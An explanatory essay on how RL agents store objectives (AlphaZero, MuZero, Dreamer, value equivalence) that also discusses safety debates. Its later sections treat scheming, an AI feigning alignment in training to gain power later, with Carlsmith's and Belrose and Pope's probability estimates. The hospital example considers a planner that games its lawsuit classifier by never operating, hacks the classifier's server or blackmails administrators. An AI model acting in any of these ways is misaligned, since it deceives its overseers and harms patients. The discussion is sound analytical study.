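# Explicit objectives in planning agents and objectives learned end-to-end

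## What an explicit objective is, and why its location matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, improves by trial and error at collecting reward. The agent's designers choose the reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens at each step. Where that objective ends up inside the finished agent depends on the design. Chess engines keep it in a part built for that purpose and consult it before every move, so an engineer can open up the program and point to the objective. Other agents are single neural networks, large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights, with no part reserved for a goal, and nobody knows in advance whether such a network contains an objective that an engineer could point to. AI safety researchers disagree about whether gradient descent, the procedure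 that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce an error, would build a separate goal component if no designer put one in.

### A robot and its charger

Riddle (1998), in university lecture notes on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that has to learn to dock with its battery charger. The reward function gives +100 for any action that immediately connects the robot to the charger and 0 for every other action. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, three moves from the charger by the left corridor and five by the right.

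The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. At the junction, it might give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1. The value function estimates the total future reward expected from a situation. Both corridors end in the same +100, so the reward function alone favours neither, but designers usually shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, the left-hand route is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 at the junction, and the right-hand route 100 × 0.9⁴, or about 66.

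A world model predicts what follows from an action, for instance that a left turn puts the robot in the corridor with the charger. A robot often can't look up its reward function in advance, so it may also learn a reward predictor, which estimates the reward an action will bring. A planner compares possible futures before acting. Here it would run both routes through the world model, add up the predicted rewards, and send the robot left because that route totals 81 against 66 for the other. Most problems have far too many futures to list, so a planner such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) concentrates its search on the branches that look promising so far.

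Reward and value are easy to confuse. Designers can quickly rewrite a reward function, which defines the reward an agent receives. A value function predicts future reward, so changing the reward function immediately makes every stored value out of date.

### The factored agent and the single network

A fully factored agent has a separate world model, planner and reward function, and an engineer can replace any one of them without changing the others. To send the office robot to the printer instead of the charger, the engineer moves the +100 reward from the charger to the printer. The planner searches the same floor plan as before, and the robot takes a sensible route on its first attempt. If someone blocks the left-hand corridor instead, only the world model has to change, and the planner then sends the robot to the right using the old objective.

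Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrate this flexibility with an automated taxi in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. Their "goal-based" taxi combines information about its destination with predictions about the results of its actions, so a new destination is enough to change its behaviour. When it starts to rain, the taxi can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly. They contrast it with a "reflex" taxi that follows rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". Its rules for when to turn work for only one destination, so the designer must replace them all to send it somewhere else. The reflex taxi decides faster because the designer has already worked out the right actions.

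A single network that maps observations to actions, such as camera images to motor commands, is the learned version of the reflex taxi. Training raises the probability of actions that led to reward until the robot reliably turns left at the junction. The network then directly outputs the action that a planner would have to compute each time. This is called amortisation, and it saves a great deal of computation when the robot acts. But no designer has marked any weight as "the charger", and the only dependable way to redirect the robot to the printer is to train it again.

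Many agents fall between these extremes. If a robot stores a value function and no world model, an engineer can inspect the value it assigns to each place, but those values depend on the old charger location and corridor layout.

### How engineers train the weights, and how they lay out the system

People often confuse how engineers trained a system's weights with whether they gave the objective its own component. The term "end-to-end" causes much of this confusion, as work on self-driving cars shows. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines an end-to-end system by its layout, as one in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages its engineers train it in. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, apply the term more widely. They include early single networks that output controls directly, such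 as ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, and "modular end-to-end" systems such as UniAD, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but optimise them together. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) explains that modular designs attract interest because they combine the system-wide optimisation of joint training with the clear structure of a modular pipeline.

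Strictly, end-to-end training means adjusting all of a system's weights together by gradient descent on one overall loss, the number that measures the system's error. It doesn't determine how the system is structured. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games without knowing their rules in advance, is a clear example. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained all its parameters jointly, but they also gave it separate outputs for reward, value and policy, and a tree search that uses those outputs before every action. Its loss measures only how accurate the three predictions are. The search pushes the system towards high reward by picking out better actions and supplying the targets that the network learns to match.

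Dreamer, another agent with a learned world model, also has a designated place for reward, but its designers trained it differently. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version as three networks, each with its own loss: a world model that includes a reward predictor, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that serves as the policy. In the second version, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their learning cannot change how it represents the environment.

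The remaining combinations have no separate component for the objective. Engineers can train a single driving network all at once, as with ALVINN, or train its vision layers first and the steering afterwards; the 2020 survey would count both as end-to-end. Evidence that joint training usually beats assembling separately trained modules does not by itself show that a trained network will have no goal component, since MuZero is trained jointly and has one.

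### Three tests

An agent passes the location test if its objective is in a designated component, meaning one that the designers set aside for it. The charger robot passes if it has a reward function or reward predictor that an engineer can find without studying the weights. A single network could fail the test and still, in principle, have developed something that works like a reward predictor during training, but finding it would require investigating the network's internals.

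The steering test is whether that component influences choices at decision time. A reward predictor can heavily shape an agent during training and have no role afterwards, as in Dreamer. Dreamer's actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of events that the world model generates, 16 steps long in the third version, and the reward predictor scores those sequences. When the agent acts in the real environment, Hafner and colleagues sample an action from the actor, with no lookahead. Deleting the reward predictor from a trained Dreamer agent would therefore not change its next action. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dreamer's approach "background planning" and contrasts it with that of its predecessor PlaNet, which used its model to plan while acting.

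The replacement test is whether someone can change the component's contents without damaging the agent's abilities. It is the most demanding of the three tests because it depends on the rest of the agent as well as on the component. If the robot's policy and values already depend on the charger being the goal, writing "printer" into the reward function will not by itself produce a good printer-seeking robot. A system that passes has a goal slot, a part that holds its goal and whose contents an engineer could replace without changing the system's abilities.

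Some systems make only part of their objective explicit. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on learned driving, describes a driving network from the company Wayve that learned from human drivers and takes a route map showing the destination as one of its inputs. A passenger can change the destination without retraining the network, but can't change how the car weighs speed against comfort or caution, because that is encoded in the network's weights.

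| Design | Objective in a designated component? | Steers choices at decision time? | Replaceable while abilities survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded planner (the chess engine Stockfish, 2016) | Yes, a handcrafted evaluation function | Yes, the search compares positions by it | Mostly; some search shortcuts presuppose the old evaluation |
| AlphaZero | Yes, the score for a win, draw or loss, with a learned value estimate | Yes, through tree search | In part; the learned value and policy still fit the old score |
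| MuZero | Yes, reward and value outputs | Yes, through tree search | In part; the world model may also lack what a new objective needs |
| Dreamer | Yes, a reward predictor and a critic | No, the actor chooses alone | Only after the actor and critic retrain; the world model may carry over |
| Pure policy network | No | No designated part exists to do so | No; the whole network needs retraining |

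The answers in the last column are inferred from how each system works, not from experiments in which someone made the swap, so they deserve less confidence than those in the other two columns.

Even a hand-coded planner can have assumptions about its objective built into its search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish worked. Stockfish scored a position with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, using tuned weights, and searched ahead for the move with the best guaranteed score. An engineer could change the weights and the search would still run. But to search quickly, Stockfish skipped some lines of play, using rules that in some cases assumed that passing the turn is worse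 than moving, or relied on the value of captured pieces. In a chess variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, those rules would skip important moves.

AlphaZero replaced the handcrafted evaluation with a neural network that estimates the outcome of the game and suggests moves to a tree search. The rules of the game score the final position at -1, 0 or +1. These scores are a fully explicit objective and are easy to change, but the network would still predict the old outcome from unfinished positions and suggest moves that won under the old scores. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. This is only weak evidence about what happens when the objective alone changes, because Go also has a different board and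 different legal moves.

MuZero's and Dreamer's world models keep different information. MuZero's model needs only to predict rewards, values and policies well. Its internal state doesn't have to match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct what the agent observed. Researchers call matching rewards and values "value equivalence". A MuZero-style robot that only ever earned reward at the charger might have no trace of the printer in its internal state, since the printer never affected any reward. Dreamer's model must also reconstruct its inputs. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a version without that requirement, explains that reconstruction forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. A Dreamer-style robot is therefore more likely to represent the printer. So the agent that fails the steering test may have the more reusable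 world model, and a designer who wants an agent to pass that test and have a reusable model has to design for both.

### Clean and messy goals

Whether trained systems come to resemble the top or the bottom of the table matters to people who worry about the goals of advanced AI, because much of their reasoning assumes an answer. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) makes this assumption explicit, observing that talk of an AI's goals tends to divide its cognition into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine" made up of its world model, its reasoning about means and ends and its other capabilities. In the section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he calls an agent that does divide this way "clean". A "messy" agent's goal-directed behaviour emerges instead from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", and its final goals are hard to separate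 from its subgoals, beliefs or skills.

Carlsmith treats the distinction as a spectrum and suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle. People can take on an arbitrary new task and reason their way through it, often decently on the first try, so in that respect they do well on the replacement test, although nobody has found their goal slot. Yet a bond trader who has amortised this kind of reasoning into rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons out every trade, and those rules would work badly in the cryptocurrency market.

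Carlsmith's example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm bears more directly on replacement. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, since Bob's horror at the work slows him down. Bob's compassion is part of both his values and how he works, so no one could set him to work on Fred's goal and expect Fred's performance. Carlsmith grants that AIs could be different, and that many people do well at jobs they hold only for the money. He also says he is not fully clear on the distinction, since even the cleanest computation consists of small steps that do not look goal-directed on their own. The three tests avoid some of this difficulty because they apply to particular components, but the difficulty remains when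 training produced the component and nobody designed it.

In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, so that an inner goal comes first and behaviour follows from it. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only categorises patterns of behaviour. On that view, an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to sum them up as a goal. Belrose and Pope also think it would be inefficient for training to keep a goal separate from everything else, but their reductionism does not rest on that. They hold that realism fails even for an AI with an explicit internal objective and a search procedure, because the whole system's behaviour also depends on its other parts. A reductionist can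 therefore agree that AlphaZero passes the location test and still deny that the designated component contains AlphaZero's real goal. A system that passed the replacement test would be harder for a reductionist to dismiss, because changing one part of it would redirect everything else.

Scheming means that an AI pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. A central argument for expecting it is that very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would lead it to earn high reward without scheming, so training should more often produce a schemer. If AIs have goal slots, meaning that their goals are stored apart from the rest of the system, there is something definite to count, and a small change to the slot could turn an honest agent into a schemer. If goals and abilities are tangled together, Carlsmith accepts that the change might require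 reworking much of the agent. Belrose and Pope object that counting goals then proves no more than counting the ways a network could fit its training data and fail on everything else, which trained networks mostly do not do. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a coherently goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that developers train with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less for future AI systems in general. Part of that gap, but not all of it, depends on whether goals are separate from the rest of the system.

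## How AlphaZero and MuZero store and compute their objective

AlphaZero and MuZero both keep their objective in a designated place. AlphaZero stores the rule that defines a win and applies it whenever a simulated game ends. MuZero has no such rule inside its search and relies on learned estimates of the result. The two algorithms are similar in most other respects, so comparing them shows what changes when a learned estimate replaces a rule.

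### AlphaZero's scoring rule and value estimate

AlphaZero uses a simulator and a neural network. The simulator is ordinary code containing the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It computes the position that follows a move, lists the legal moves, detects the end of the game and scores the final position. The network's policy head gives each move a probability, and its value head outputs a single number, v, that estimates the final score.

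AlphaZero's reward function is the scoring rule, which is simple but involves some design choices. A draw scores exactly halfway between a loss and a win, so AlphaZero values a certain draw the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A designer who wanted a player that took more risks could score draws at -0.5 and retrain. Silver and colleagues also stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws.

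During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree built by earlier simulations, favouring moves with a high average result so far, a high probability from the policy head and few previous visits, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The value head scores that position unless the game is over, in which case the search uses the true result from the simulator. The search then adds the score to the running average of every move on the path.

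The stage of the game determines which of these two sources matters more. In an opening position, hardly any simulations reach checkmate, so nearly all the numbers come from the value head. In a mating attack, many come from the scoring rule. If an engineer reversed the scoring rule without retraining the network, AlphaZero would probably start to avoid checkmates that its search can reach, while still building strong attacking positions in the opening.

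The scoring rule also supplies the training signal. AlphaZero plays against itself, and at the end of each game the rules produce a result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights small. In chess, training used 44 million games, each with a single result of -1, 0 or +1, and the value head learns what wins entirely from those results. The results affect the policy head only indirectly, through the search it learns to imitate.

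### MuZero's three functions

MuZero has to plan without a simulator, so Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns past observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a hidden state s₀, an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state.
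- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a real board.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once, g three times, and f to each resulting hidden state. It never converts a hidden state back into a board. The table lists each task AlphaZero's simulator performed and what became of it in MuZero.

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
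|---|---|---|
| Find the position after an imagined move | Simulator | Dynamics function |
| List legal moves in the real position | Simulator | The game environment |
| Exclude illegal moves deeper in the search | Simulator | Policy head, which learns to give them little probability |
| Stop the search when a game ends | Simulator | Nothing; the search can continue |
| Score a finished game inside the search | Scoring rule | Value head |
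| Score a finished game for training | Scoring rule | The game environment |

MuZero's search does not treat finished games specially, so it can keep simulating moves after a simulated checkmate. To handle this, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game during training as a state that the agent never leaves, so the value head learns to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero's network has to predict some outcomes that AlphaZero's simulator determines from the rules, such as a draw after too many moves without progress. To let MuZero predict these draws in chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the last 100 board positions as input, compared with 8 for AlphaZero.

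MuZero's reward function still exists, but it is part of the environment, where it scores real games. AlphaZero uses its reward function while choosing a move, whereas MuZero uses only what it learned from past results.

### The three-part loss

MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the observations up to some moment, applies the dynamics function to the next five actions that the agent actually took, and compares its predictions with what happened:

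loss = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The reward error compares each predicted reward with the environment's actual reward. The policy error compares the policy head's probabilities with the search's visit shares, as in AlphaZero. The value error compares the predicted value v with a target z, which in board games is the final result. Gradient descent passes all these errors back through the dynamics function to the representation function.

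Atari games can last up to 30 minutes and give points throughout, so Schrittwieser and colleagues built the value target differently:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

Here u is a real reward, γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards at each step, and ν is the value that MuZero's search computed ten steps later. γ is 0.997, so ν has a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97. Each target contains ten real rewards, and MuZero's estimate covers the rest of the game. The value head is therefore a less direct record of the reward function in Atari than in chess, where every target is the actual result of a game.

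For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the reward error from the loss because no reward arrives before the end of the game. The reward output therefore has no training signal, and the network represents the objective through its value head. In chess, the value head estimates who will win from any position, but no component of MuZero defines winning.

### Selection, expansion and backup

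Every simulation in MuZero's search follows the same cycle. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the cycle into four phases, while Schrittwieser and colleagues combine two of them and count three.

In the selection phase, the simulation starts from s₀ and repeatedly chooses the action with the highest sum of average value and a bonus for promising but little-explored actions, until it picks one that no earlier simulation has tried from that state. In the expansion phase, the dynamics function computes that action's reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function computes the new state's policy and value. The search stores these results, so each simulation calls each function at most once.

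Backup carries the result to the actions that led there. For a simulation of l steps, the return counted from step k is the predicted rewards along the rest of the path, plus the value of the last state, all with the appropriate discount:

Gₖ = rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rₗ + γˡ⁻ᵏvₗ

Each action on the path has a visit count N and an average value Q. Backup replaces Q with (N × Q + G) / (N + 1) and raises N by one.

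The update Schrittwieser and colleagues published gives each action the return counted from the state it leads to, which would leave out the reward for the action itself. *OptionZero* (2025), which extends MuZero with actions several moves long, matches Gₖ to the action taken from state k, so that action's reward is included. The Atari example below does the same. The two versions can differ in Atari, but they agree in board games, where every intermediate reward is zero.

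### A checkmate three moves away

Suppose White is to move, and a simulation follows White's move A, Black's reply B and White's move C, which gives checkmate. No earlier simulation has tried C. The numbers are hypothetical, with every value on the scale from -1 to +1 from White's side. (The programs reverse the sign when they choose for Black.)

| Move | Before | AlphaZero after | MuZero after, if v = 0.92 | MuZero after, if v = 0.20 |
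|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 visits, average 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.362 | 0.290 |
| B | 3 visits, average 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.200 |
| C | No visits | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.200 |

AlphaZero's simulator detects the checkmate and returns +1, so the new average for A is (9 × 0.30 + 1) / 10 = 0.37. In MuZero, the rewards are zero and board games have no discount, so the return at every step is the value head's estimate of the last state. If the value head has learned that this kind of position is won, it returns something close to 1, and the two searches barely differ. If it wrongly returns 0.20, the average for A falls from 0.30 to 0.29, even though the line ends in checkmate.

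AlphaZero could make the same mistake one move earlier, when its value head scores the position before C. But once its search reaches the checkmate, the scoring rule corrects the error, and every later visit to C adds another +1. MuZero's search has no such correction, but MuZero still matched AlphaZero's playing strength in all three board games, so errors of this kind must have been too small or rare to lose it many games.

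### Three moves in Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player earns 10 points for a pellet and 200 for the first ghost eaten after a power pellet. Suppose a simulation predicts a pellet on the first move, nothing on the second and a ghost on the third, and the value head estimates another 1,000 points from there. With γ at 0.997, the backup gives:

- Third action: 200 + 0.997 × 1,000 = 1,197.0
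- Second action: 0 + 0.997 × 1,197.0 = 1,193.4
- First action: 10 + 0.997 × 1,193.4 = 1,199.8

The reward predictor supplies 208.8 of that last total and the value head 991.0. If the first action already had four visits and an average of 1,100, its new average is about 1,120.

Since Atari scores have no fixed range, MuZero rescales each average value before it selects the next action, using the lowest and highest average values in the tree. If those were 900 and 1,300, an average of 1,120 would become 0.55. The search therefore depends on how the options compare with one another, and multiplying every predicted reward and value by ten would leave it unchanged.

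Suppose an engineer changes only the reward predictor in this example, so that eating a ghost loses 200 points. The path above now totals 10 − 198.8 + 991.0, or about 802. A path that takes the pellet and avoids the ghost, with the same value at the end, totals about 1,001, so MuZero would avoid the ghost three moves away. But the value head's 1,000 points still include the reward for ghosts the old agent would have eaten later, so MuZero would continue to favour positions that are good for hunting them. The example is hypothetical, but the backup formula implies that the new reward has a direct effect only on the moves the search covers.

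### From visit counts to a move

After the last simulation, both systems choose a move by how many times the search visited each action from the current state, rather than by the highest average value. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It gives each action a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and a lower temperature T favours the most visited action more strongly. If 50 simulations visited three actions 30, 15 and 5 times, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.25, which Schrittwieser and colleagues used in Atari for the last quarter of training, the first action's probability rises to about 94%. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

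Because the search revisits actions with high averages, visits tend to follow predicted reward and value, although the policy head also influences them. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) presents MuZero's search as an algorithm that returns the visit shares and the average return over all simulations. In training, the visit shares become targets for the policy head, and the average return is the ν used to complete later value targets in Atari. A predicted reward can therefore affect the next move and, through training, every component that guides later searches.

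### Why the world model fits one reward function

The same is true of the dynamics function, and the theory of value equivalence explains why. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a "model" in reinforcement learning consists of the probabilities of moving between states and a reward function. The theory compares such models by the values they produce.

Value equivalence relies on the Bellman update, a one-step calculation of how good a state is. Given a policy and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update adds the expected reward for the next action to the discounted v of the state that follows. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if both produce the same Bellman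 update for every pairing of a policy with a function.

Such a model can be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot pushes a swing door that opens half the time. If the door opens, the robot reaches a hallway worth 100; otherwise it stays in a room worth 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, pushing is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Now suppose a model predicts that the robot always ends up on a doorstep worth 50. That never happens, but the model also gives 0.9 × 50 = 45, so a planner using it will value the push correctly.

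The designers then change the reward function to send the robot to a printer on the doorstep. The doorstep is now worth 100, the hallway 80 and the room 40. Pushing the door is really worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, but the model gives 0.9 × 100 = 90 because it still predicts that the robot always ends up on the doorstep. The transition part of the model hasn't changed, but its old errors now matter, so a model that only has to get one set of values right may be useless for another.

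A model can depend more or less closely on the original reward function. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions that a model must match can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that a rich enough collection leaves only the true model. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 independent dimensions. By their bound, a model that matches two independent functions under four independent policies may still have as many as 320 of these free, and it takes ten independent functions to fix the transitions completely. A model that matched all ten would work with any reward function.

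Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied a looser requirement, that the model give each policy the same long-run value as the real environment does. Many inaccurate models can meet this requirement even when it applies to every policy, and a planner that uses any of them will still find an optimal policy. In one example, where an agent navigates a grid of four rooms, the learned model contained many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, but the errors cancelled out and every policy had the correct value. They also proved that if a feature of the environment never affects value, a model can give that feature any behaviour. For a robot that earns reward only at its charger, the model could predict that the printer moves through walls.

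MuZero's training comes close to this looser requirement. With some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that reducing MuZero's loss also reduces the error in long-run value for one policy, the one the agent is currently following. This is a weak constraint, because their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. When they also trained MuZero to match the values of its past policies, its median score across 57 Atari games improved. Their 2020 paper had suggested that MuZero's many predictions might cover enough policies and functions to support planning in complex environments, and that this perhaps explained its strong results. Neither analysis shows how much a trained MuZero retains about things that never earned reward.

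The 2020 paper's experiments suggest why a designer might accept this narrowness. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, limiting the complexity of both, in small environments such as a grid of rooms and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the grid and a simple catching game their advantage was largest when the limits were tightest. For an agent with limited capacity and a single objective, a world model that ignores everything irrelevant to that objective can be the better choice, which is some reason to doubt that training would keep knowledge and goals apart. But the researchers chose the value-equivalent loss themselves. They also tested each model only on the reward function it was built for, so the experiments don't show whether the more general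 models would have done better on a second task.

### Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeCun's cost module

Other designs with learned world models use the objective at different times. Dreamer doesn't use its reward predictor when acting, so the edit from the Ms. Pac-Man example, which could change MuZero's next move, would have no effect until Dreamer's actor had trained on new imagined sequences. Dreamer also has a component that predicts whether an episode will continue, so unlike MuZero, it models endings explicitly.

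TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023 for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot arm, uses its learned objective to plan before every action. It generates hundreds of short action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned value for the final state, and refines the best ones. It then carries out only the first action and plans again. The score has the same form as MuZero's G₀, with a planning horizon of three steps, so the value estimate again accounts for most of the long-term objective. The world model is trained to predict its own future hidden states as well as reward and value. Hansen, Su and Wang trained one version on 80 tasks, giving every component a learned vector for the current task as an extra input. Replacing that vector switches the agent to another task it was trained on, but doesn't give it an arbitrary new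 goal.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a stricter division in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His design has a cost module with two parts. A fixed intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent uses its world model to search for actions that keep the total low. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost fixed so that learning could not change the agent's basic drives. Like AlphaZero, the design combines a fixed rule with a learned forecast, but its rule would score states predicted by a learned world model. An error in that model could therefore produce the wrong cost even though the rule is fixed.

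Implementations by LeCun and his colleagues have concentrated on the world model and used a much simpler cost. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video, and its robot-control version then learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of robot recordings, without any reward. A person sets the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture in the model's internal representation. DINO-WM, a 2024 system that LeCun co-wrote, plans in a similar way. Neither has LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost or his trainable critic. But a user can change the goal without retraining by supplying a different picture, so these systems come closer to having a goal slot than MuZero does. The goal has to be something a picture can show and close enough for a short search to reach. For pick-and-place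 tasks, the V-JEPA 2 team gave the robot a series of intermediate pictures, which partly served the purpose of MuZero's value function.

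## What a planner's search actually optimises

AlphaZero's scoring rule is clearly an explicit objective, but that doesn't settle whether winning is AlphaZero's goal, because learned estimates guide most of its search.

### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent on reward does not usually produce an agent that pursues reward. He argued that reward instead strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no routine for seeking the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would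 reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. He was less cautious in the original text, where he wrote that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, though the design would substantially affect which values an agent developed. He also accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with unlimited computing power, maximises reward by definition, but he thought it had no practical relevance.

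Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that planning is too important to treat as an exception. He argues that if AlphaZero's search ran for long enough, it would cover the whole game tree, every line would end in a finished game, and the scoring rule would supply every value, so errors in the value head would no longer affect the result. He regards the network as a cache, a store of answers the search would otherwise have to work out again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. He also notes that Go programs using MCTS would give up territory when they were ahead if this made victory more certain, and took big risks when they were behind, because their reward depended on winning and ignored the margin.

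Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if it chooses its actions mainly by searching over the true reward, as in AIXI or a search that calculates backwards from every possible ending. He denies that AlphaZero does this, because its search relies on an evaluator that past reward shaped. The whole system might pursue winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger that correlated with reward during training. He maintains that this lesson applies to planners, although his essay analysed only model-free agents.

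Turner and Gwern agree about unlimited search and disagree about AlphaZero as it runs. The Go programs' cautious play is good evidence against territory as their goal. But it can't show whether they optimise the scoring rule or the output of a value head that predicts the score accurately, since both lead to the same moves. Only positions where the two differ could show that.

The cache analogy also leaves out two things the network does. AlphaZero's value head estimates the value of positions that no search has examined, whereas a cache only returns answers the program has already computed. Its policy head affects which calculations the program runs, which a cache doesn't usually do. Training corrects the network mainly on the kinds of positions that self-play reaches, and these cover a lot of chess. An agent with far more actions than it could try, some of them irreversible, would have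 fewer chances to discover its errors.

### A hospital that never operates

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope support their case against goal realism with the example of a hospital planning system. The system asks a language model for N possible operation plans, uses a classifier trained on past cases to estimate the odds that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier passes the location and steering tests. Yet they say that "minimise lawsuits" need not describe what the system does, because its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to propose. They compare the classifier to a Bayesian update, in which new evidence multiplies the prior odds of each option.

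Suppose 90% of the model's proposals are ordinary operations, 9.9% are operations with extra safety checks, and 0.1% are plans to clean the operating room indefinitely. The classifier rates cleaning as safest and ordinary operations as riskiest. The system will choose cleaning if any of the N proposals is a cleaning plan, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Plans sampled (N) | Ordinary operation | Extra checks | Endless cleaning |
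|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

Belrose and Pope's comparison of the classifier to an update on the model's prior works well at N = 10, where the classifier shifts that prior in a sensible direction. The comparison is still formally correct at N = 10,000, but there the prior matters only because it determines which plans can appear. An update can be weak or overwhelming, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifier has little to do with the system's goal.

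Their second claim is that a very large N would produce adversarial examples, inputs that get extreme scores by exploiting a classifier's weaknesses. Their example is endless cleaning without any surgery, and the table also shows that more search leads there. Developers see a similar problem when they optimise language models too hard against a learned reward model. But the example combines two different faults. If a hospital that never operates does face fewer lawsuits, the classifier is right and the designers chose a bad objective. If patients would sue over the missing operations, the classifier is wrong. In both cases, the system optimises the classifier's score more strongly as N grows. The example is therefore better evidence that a component's label can misdescribe what it measures than that the component is irrelevant.

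Belrose and Pope also argue that no amount of search would make this system choose a plan to hack the server that runs the classifier, or to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned simple features that separate safe historical plans from risky ones, and a plan with a lot of checking and cleaning would score better on those features than a blackmail plan. This argument is convincing for a classifier that judges plans by their resemblance to past plans, but less so for a planner that scores each plan's predicted outcome, since successful blackmail would also end surgical lawsuits.

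They anticipate the objection that a real internal optimiser would not work by one round of random sampling. They reply that any such optimiser would still use an internal classifier's scores to select among computations, and that any further bias in its method would make its behaviour follow the scores even less. This reply assumes that the scores come from a learned classifier. In AlphaZero, a rule scores every finished game that the search reaches, and no sequence of legal moves can make the rule record a loss as a win.

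### The quantity that the visits maximise

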